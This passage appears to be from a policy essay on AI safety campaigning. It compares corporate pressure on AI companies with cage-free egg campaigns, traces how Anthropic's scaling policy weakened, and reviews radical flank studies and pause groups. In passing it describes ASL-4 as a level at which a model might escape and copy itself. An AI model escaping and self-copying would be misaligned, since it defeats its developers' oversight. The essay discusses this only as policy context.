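Harris replied to Johnston that campaigners need less force to disrupt a company's business than to change its policy. He cited death penalty opponents, who had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs. Disrupting an AI company might amount to a small local pause, even if the company agreed to nothing. Harris also thought the race between AI companies could help campaigners, since a company that fears falling behind has more to lose from a delay of a few months. Johnston found this persuasive and became less sure of his objection.

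Harris's reply seems limited, judging by the invented numbers. If three months of delay cost the company $6 billion, a protest that delayed it by one month might cost it around $2 billion. That would be enough to win safety measures that take two weeks, but not a three-month delay. Harris had not worked out how campaigners could cause such a disruption.

### Vague promises and who checks them

A promise is of little use if nobody can tell whether the company kept it. Johnston warned that food companies happily say they are "committed to animal welfare" but resist naming a standard, such as the egg industry's own cage-free guidelines, because a specific promise exposes them to liability. He feared that AI companies would do the same. Harris agreed this was a risk but did not think it made campaigns much less promising.

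Even a specific promise leaves room for interpretation. IHG counts hotels that serve no eggs as meeting its egg commitment. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and says it will "continue to monitor" availability and price in other regions.

Johnston took his solution from campaigns for slower-growing chickens. Advocates did not yet know which breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier, G.A.P., approved once researchers at the University of Guelph had finished their work. He wanted a similar body for AI. Groups such as ARC and Apollo Research were developing tests for dangerous models, and a trusted certifier with few conflicts of interest would decide which tests were good enough. Even before the tests existed, a company could promise to run any that the certifier approved and to publish the results. Johnston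 did not want companies to commit to a single test developer, because that developer's standards might fall later.

A contributor to the Forum's 2023 debate on pausing, who worked at an AI company, favoured a conditional pause and accepted that public pressure would get more done. But they expected pressure to make companies spend their effort on looking good to the public instead of on the most useful safety work, which is technical and hard to explain. In the extreme case, companies might replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. The contributor compared this with environmental policies that look good but may achieve little, such as bans on plastic straws.

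They also thought that combining moderate and radical groups works only when the right policy is fairly clear. This helps explain why cage-free campaigns succeeded, since shoppers can understand what a cage is. Hardly anyone outside AI, however, can judge whether a test would catch a dangerous model.

The contributor was more trusting about conditional pauses and did not expect the leading companies to game them in the short term. They cited OpenAI's Superalignment programme, a large effort to control AI systems smarter than people, as evidence that the company cared about safety. OpenAI disbanded the team behind it in May 2024.

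### What happened to Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023 without facing a campaign like the one against Ahold Delhaize. The policy's history is therefore better evidence about whether companies keep promises than about how to get companies to make them.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they might be. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards at that level. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

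In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from soon afterwards, the two speakers called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" because the company had not yet written the tests and safeguards for ASL-4, the level at which a model might be able to escape and copy itself. Both put the chance that Anthropic would write them within two years, or before it needed them, at around 60 percent. One speaker worried that people would stop pressing Anthropic because of the policy, and that the company would then fail to write the tests and safeguards.

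This speaker would have preferred companies to publish "conditional pause commitments", stating when they would stop and restart. The speaker also saw a conflict between using an RSP as a forecast and using it as a binding commitment. A company can be frank when forecasting what it will probably do, but managers have a reason to leave the hardest decisions out of a policy that binds the company. The other speaker thought it was mostly good that an RSP made it harder for a company to weaken its safety rules later, and added that a written policy makes it easier for staff to object or blow the whistle.

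Anthropic later weakened the promise. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception resembled the one in METR's original materials.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop even if its rivals did not. Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It replaced the promise with regular reports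 on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

Johnston's rule helps explain both this change and the missed egg deadlines, because a company weighs the costs again when a promise falls due. In 2016 a supermarket could promise to change its eggs by 2025 at almost no expense. In 2023 Anthropic could promise to stop at danger levels that its models had not yet reached. By the time either promise might become expensive to keep, the attention that made it worthwhile could have faded. When Ahold Delhaize delayed, animal groups campaigned for another year, but no group of comparable size was in a position to do the same to Anthropic.

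The companies also gave similar excuses. Walmart said that its customers and suppliers had "not kept pace", and Anthropic pointed to its rivals and to governments. Anthropic's excuse is stronger. Cage-free eggs cost little more to produce, and Costco has shown that a large retailer can sell them and prosper, but no leading AI company has shown that it can stop for long without falling behind. Still, anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not stop, so a promise that did not hold when they kept going was worth less than it seemed.

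### The Midas Project and the embedded evaluators

Johnston later founded The Midas Project, a small watchdog that campaigns against AI companies and tracks their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project checked what each had published and found that several had missed the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had released only a draft and said it would finish within three months. In May 2025 The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed that deadline too.

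This is similar to what the Open Wing Alliance does for eggs, but it reveals less. A watchdog can see from outside whether a company has published a framework. To find out whether the company follows it, somebody has to see its unreleased models and internal records.

In late 2026 two companies began to allow this. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently on an agreed range of subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

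Elmore hoped that companies would seek out ARC's evaluations. METR grew out of ARC's evaluation team, so that hope has partly come true, though it is unclear how much outside pressure contributed.

The evaluators do only part of the job Johnston had in mind. They make it harder for a company to misreport its own safety work, which no outside watchdog could do. But METR and Apollo develop tests as well as inspecting companies, and Johnston wanted a separate body to judge the tests. The agreements also let the evaluators inspect and publish, but not hold back a model that fails. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank and that the bank cannot dismiss.

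## Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Elmore hoped that calling for a global moratorium would make weaker AI safety measures look moderate, which would be a positive radical flank effect. Others who worry about AI fear a negative effect, in which radical groups discredit everyone on their side. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s while studying the American civil rights movement.

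### How the effect might work

A radical group may help moderates by making them seem more reasonable. Someone who has just read about activists vandalising delivery trucks, for example, may think better of a group that only holds rallies. Radicals may also help by frightening officials or managers into making a deal with the moderates, as in Kankyoku's invented example of Los Angeles. But they may do harm if people who dislike the radicals start to dislike the moderates too.

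Radical demands and radical tactics may have different effects, and success can mean several things. A motorway blockade might improve people's opinion of Friends of the Earth without persuading any of them to support a carbon tax. A government might also adopt a policy even though most voters dislike the people who protested for it.

### Money for civil rights groups

Haines measured success by donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), a review of Haines's book, Mary Nell Morgan writes that he counted income from outside sources, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and the government. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, reports that he found no "white backlash", and that white donors gave more to moderate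 black organisations such as the NAACP as other groups became more radical. Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radical groups, which shows how much the label depends on the period and on which groups are being compared.

These donations may reflect pressure from radicals as well as the contrast with them, since a foundation or a government might fund a moderate group to have a calmer negotiating partner. J. Craig Jenkins of Ohio State University took a similar view in his endorsement of Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, writing that radicals may cause a backlash but make change possible by putting pressure on elites.

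Donation records cannot easily show whether the radical tactics or the moderates' support came first, though. Activists sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already attracting most of the attention and support.

### Experiments on tactics and demands

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem by randomly choosing what people read. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, everyone read about two invented animal rights groups. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating and using animals, and its members either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second group was the same for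 everyone and held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on farms.

When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the second, moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, or about 0.14 standard deviations. A second experiment, on climate groups, found a similar rise. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, as one would expect from a contrast effect. Radical demands did not significantly raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges activists by their actions because any group can easily state its aims.

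In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, and radical demands reduced it from 4.46 to 2.53. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which extreme protest reduced support for the movement responsible. In five of them, it also reduced support for the cause. Simpson and colleagues found no such drop in support for the cause.

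Later experiments have had mixed results on whether moderates gain. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, showed 485 British participants a made-up news article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful main group averaged 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard, a difference of half a standard deviation. In a second experiment, with 455 participants and an American anti-fracking movement, the main result was that the radicals lost support.

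*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. This result makes an effect as large as the original unlikely, but a sample that small could easily miss an effect of 0.14 standard deviations.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation* reports the largest experiment, which is also the least encouraging. In it, 8,001 French citizens read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies. The researchers found no evidence that a more moderate climate group benefited.

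### Surveys around real protests

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and support tended to increase most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen most.

The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth was weak. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, but average awareness rose by only about 0.2 points. On these figures, the protests would account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The UN climate conference COP27 overlapped with the protests and may explain some of the rest. Support for climate policies also rose, but that rise had no significant link to growing awareness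 of Just Stop Oil, and if anything the link was slightly negative.

In a closer example from animal advocacy, the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, in April 2023. *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* (Ostarek, Klein et al., 2025) found that people who knew more about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals immediately afterwards. Six months later this link had disappeared. The protest also brought Animal Rising new activists and much more media attention.

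Attitudes towards animals had improved overall after six months, but Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* notes that this part of the polling did not test whether the protest was responsible. These results are about the cause and the protesters, so they do not show whether groups such as The Humane League benefited.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Support for the moderate group | Support for the cause |
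|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Up 0.14 standard deviations | No fall found |
| *The activist's dilemma*, six experiments | Not the subject | Fell in five of six |
| Dasch and colleagues, first experiment | Up 0.50 standard deviations | Not the subject |
| Kane, replication | No significant change | Not the subject |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation* | No gain found | Fell for climate policies |
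| Social Change Lab, Just Stop Oil | Up slightly with awareness | No significant link with awareness |
| Ostarek and colleagues, Animal Rising | Not the subject | Fell with awareness, then recovered |

Violence is one possible explanation for the disagreement between studies. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found that radicals can help or harm moderates and thought harm more likely when the radicals use violence. But moderates gained in Dasch's first experiment, where the radicals injured someone, and in Simpson's climate experiment, where they threw stones at employees' cars. Violence therefore cannot explain all the disagreement.

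The results probably also depend on how researchers present the groups. Simpson's participants read about a radical group and then a moderate one within minutes, which the researchers admit makes contrast more likely. People who hear about the two groups weeks apart may blur them together. Social Change Lab's surveys also asked about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth together, which may have made them seem more different.

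Ozden, who has worked on Social Change Lab's studies, criticises experiments such as Feinberg's for giving every protest the same audience. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a march wins over 2% of the people who hear about it and a blockade wins over 1%. If 10,000 people hear about the march and a million hear about the blockade, the march gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. The argument works only if the blockade wins over more people than it puts off. If it puts off more, the extra publicity makes things worse.

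Researchers also disagree about whether radical protest damages the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 British adults, in which extreme protest hurt the activists' reputation but did not reduce support for climate action. Joly found the same for protests that block roads or buildings. The much larger French study found that support for policies fell.

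Few studies measure whether a movement gets what it wants. Dasch and colleagues cite two that found campaigns made more progress when they had a radical flank. They also cite a 2015 study by Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, which found no significant effect from armed groups fighting alongside nonviolent campaigns. Results from elections are worse for radicals. In one study, violent protests against racism moved white American voters towards the Republicans, and in another, Green parties lost votes near the sites of environmental sabotage.

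### What this predicts for pause groups

Johnston observed in 2023 that the groups calling for a pause made radical demands but used mild tactics. This is still largely true. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law in its name, and its American branch tells volunteers to obey the law scrupulously.

In Simpson's animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 5.12 when the other group had radical demands and mild tactics, and 4.90 when the other group was moderate in both. In the climate experiment, the averages were 70.2 and 68.4. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If AI is similar, PauseAI's demands will do little to increase public support for METR or RSPs, and these experiments offer little support for Elmore's hope that a moratorium would make other measures look moderate.

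A pause may not seem radical to the public. The radical groups in the experiments wanted to end all use of animals, or all use of fossil fuels within a year, whereas most Americans in YouGov's 2023 poll supported a pause on AI research. This makes a contrast effect less likely, but it also means PauseAI may lose less support by asking for what it wants.

The companies' opinion may also matter more than the public's. METR needs AI companies to give it access to their models, and executives may regard a halt as extreme however politely PauseAI asks for it. Elmore's argument that outside pressure would make companies welcome evaluators depends on this kind of bargaining, which the experiments did not test. The threat works only if executives believe the radicals could harm them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew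 between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, so protests alone probably did not worry the companies much.

Several activists tried a stronger tactic in 2025 by going on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Hunger strikes are hard to match to the tactics tested in the experiments, since they are extreme but don't block anyone's way or damage anything.

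### Fears of backlash

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building a mass movement for AI safety. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he warns that such a movement would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab accepts that violence can tarnish a whole movement, but thinks unpopular protest can also help. Her example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

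Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI during the Forum's 2023 debate on pausing, worried instead that campaigning would change how people in AI safety think, until they opposed useful technical research the way some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Radical flank studies do not test this, because they measure how outsiders react. Ngo did not ask people to stop campaigning, and he also criticized the inside game, saying in a later survey of AI safety experts that the field put too much emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals.

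The fear of guilt by association became more concrete in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users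 outside the field celebrated it.

PauseAI is moderate compared with someone accused of firebombing a house. It could gain support from that contrast, or lose it if people connect the group with the suspect through the Discord messages. Simpson and colleagues think a moderate group can strengthen the contrast by distancing itself from radicals, and that opponents can weaken it by presenting the two as one group. No published poll seems to test whether either incident changed support for AI safety groups or for a pause. The online jokes are poor evidence because the people who posted them may not represent the wider public.

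Some moderate organisations already distance themselves from talk of violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

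### How the split among animal advocates eased

In *The Winners' Charter*, Kankyoku describes how some radicals and moderates in the animal movement have begun to campaign together. In September 2024, activists from across the United States shared a house in Denver while campaigning for a ballot measure to ban slaughterhouses. Most were abolitionists who had never joined a welfare campaign. A housemate who worked for a welfare group asked them to join a cage-free protest at a Taco John's restaurant in a nearby suburb. About fifteen went, reluctantly and mainly out of friendship, and the police arrested them all. Kankyoku says these were the first arrests in the welfare group's 12-year history.

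Since then, he writes, a coalition that includes abolitionists has campaigned for cage-free eggs and better treatment of shrimp, as well as bans on fur and foie gras. At a later conference in Washington, Wayne Hsiung, the founder of Direct Action Everywhere, publicly apologised for having fought cage-free campaigns. He had already apologised in writing.

Kankyoku may overstate how complete the change is. He took part in the feud, wants it to be over and now works for Anima International, which mostly runs corporate welfare campaigns. He also admits that some abolitionists still reject welfare reforms, as Francione does.

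The protesters in Colorado combined a modest demand with confrontational tactics, the reverse of what Johnston saw in the pause groups. In Simpson's animal rights experiment, support for a moderate group was highest when another group combined moderate demands with radical tactics. It averaged 5.32, compared with 4.90 when the other group was moderate in both. When the other group's demands were radical, its tactics made almost no difference. The climate experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern, but neither experiment provided strong enough evidence to show that the combination mattered.

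PauseAI has also begun to make modest demands, though with milder tactics. It campaigned against Google DeepMind for breaking voluntary commitments on testing its models. A company could keep those commitments and still build more powerful AI. One volunteer says the campaigners considered how DeepMind's staff would feel. In 2026 PauseAI's American branch sent volunteers to lobby Congress. It told them to ask first for a global treaty to halt frontier AI and then, as a compromise, for a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks.
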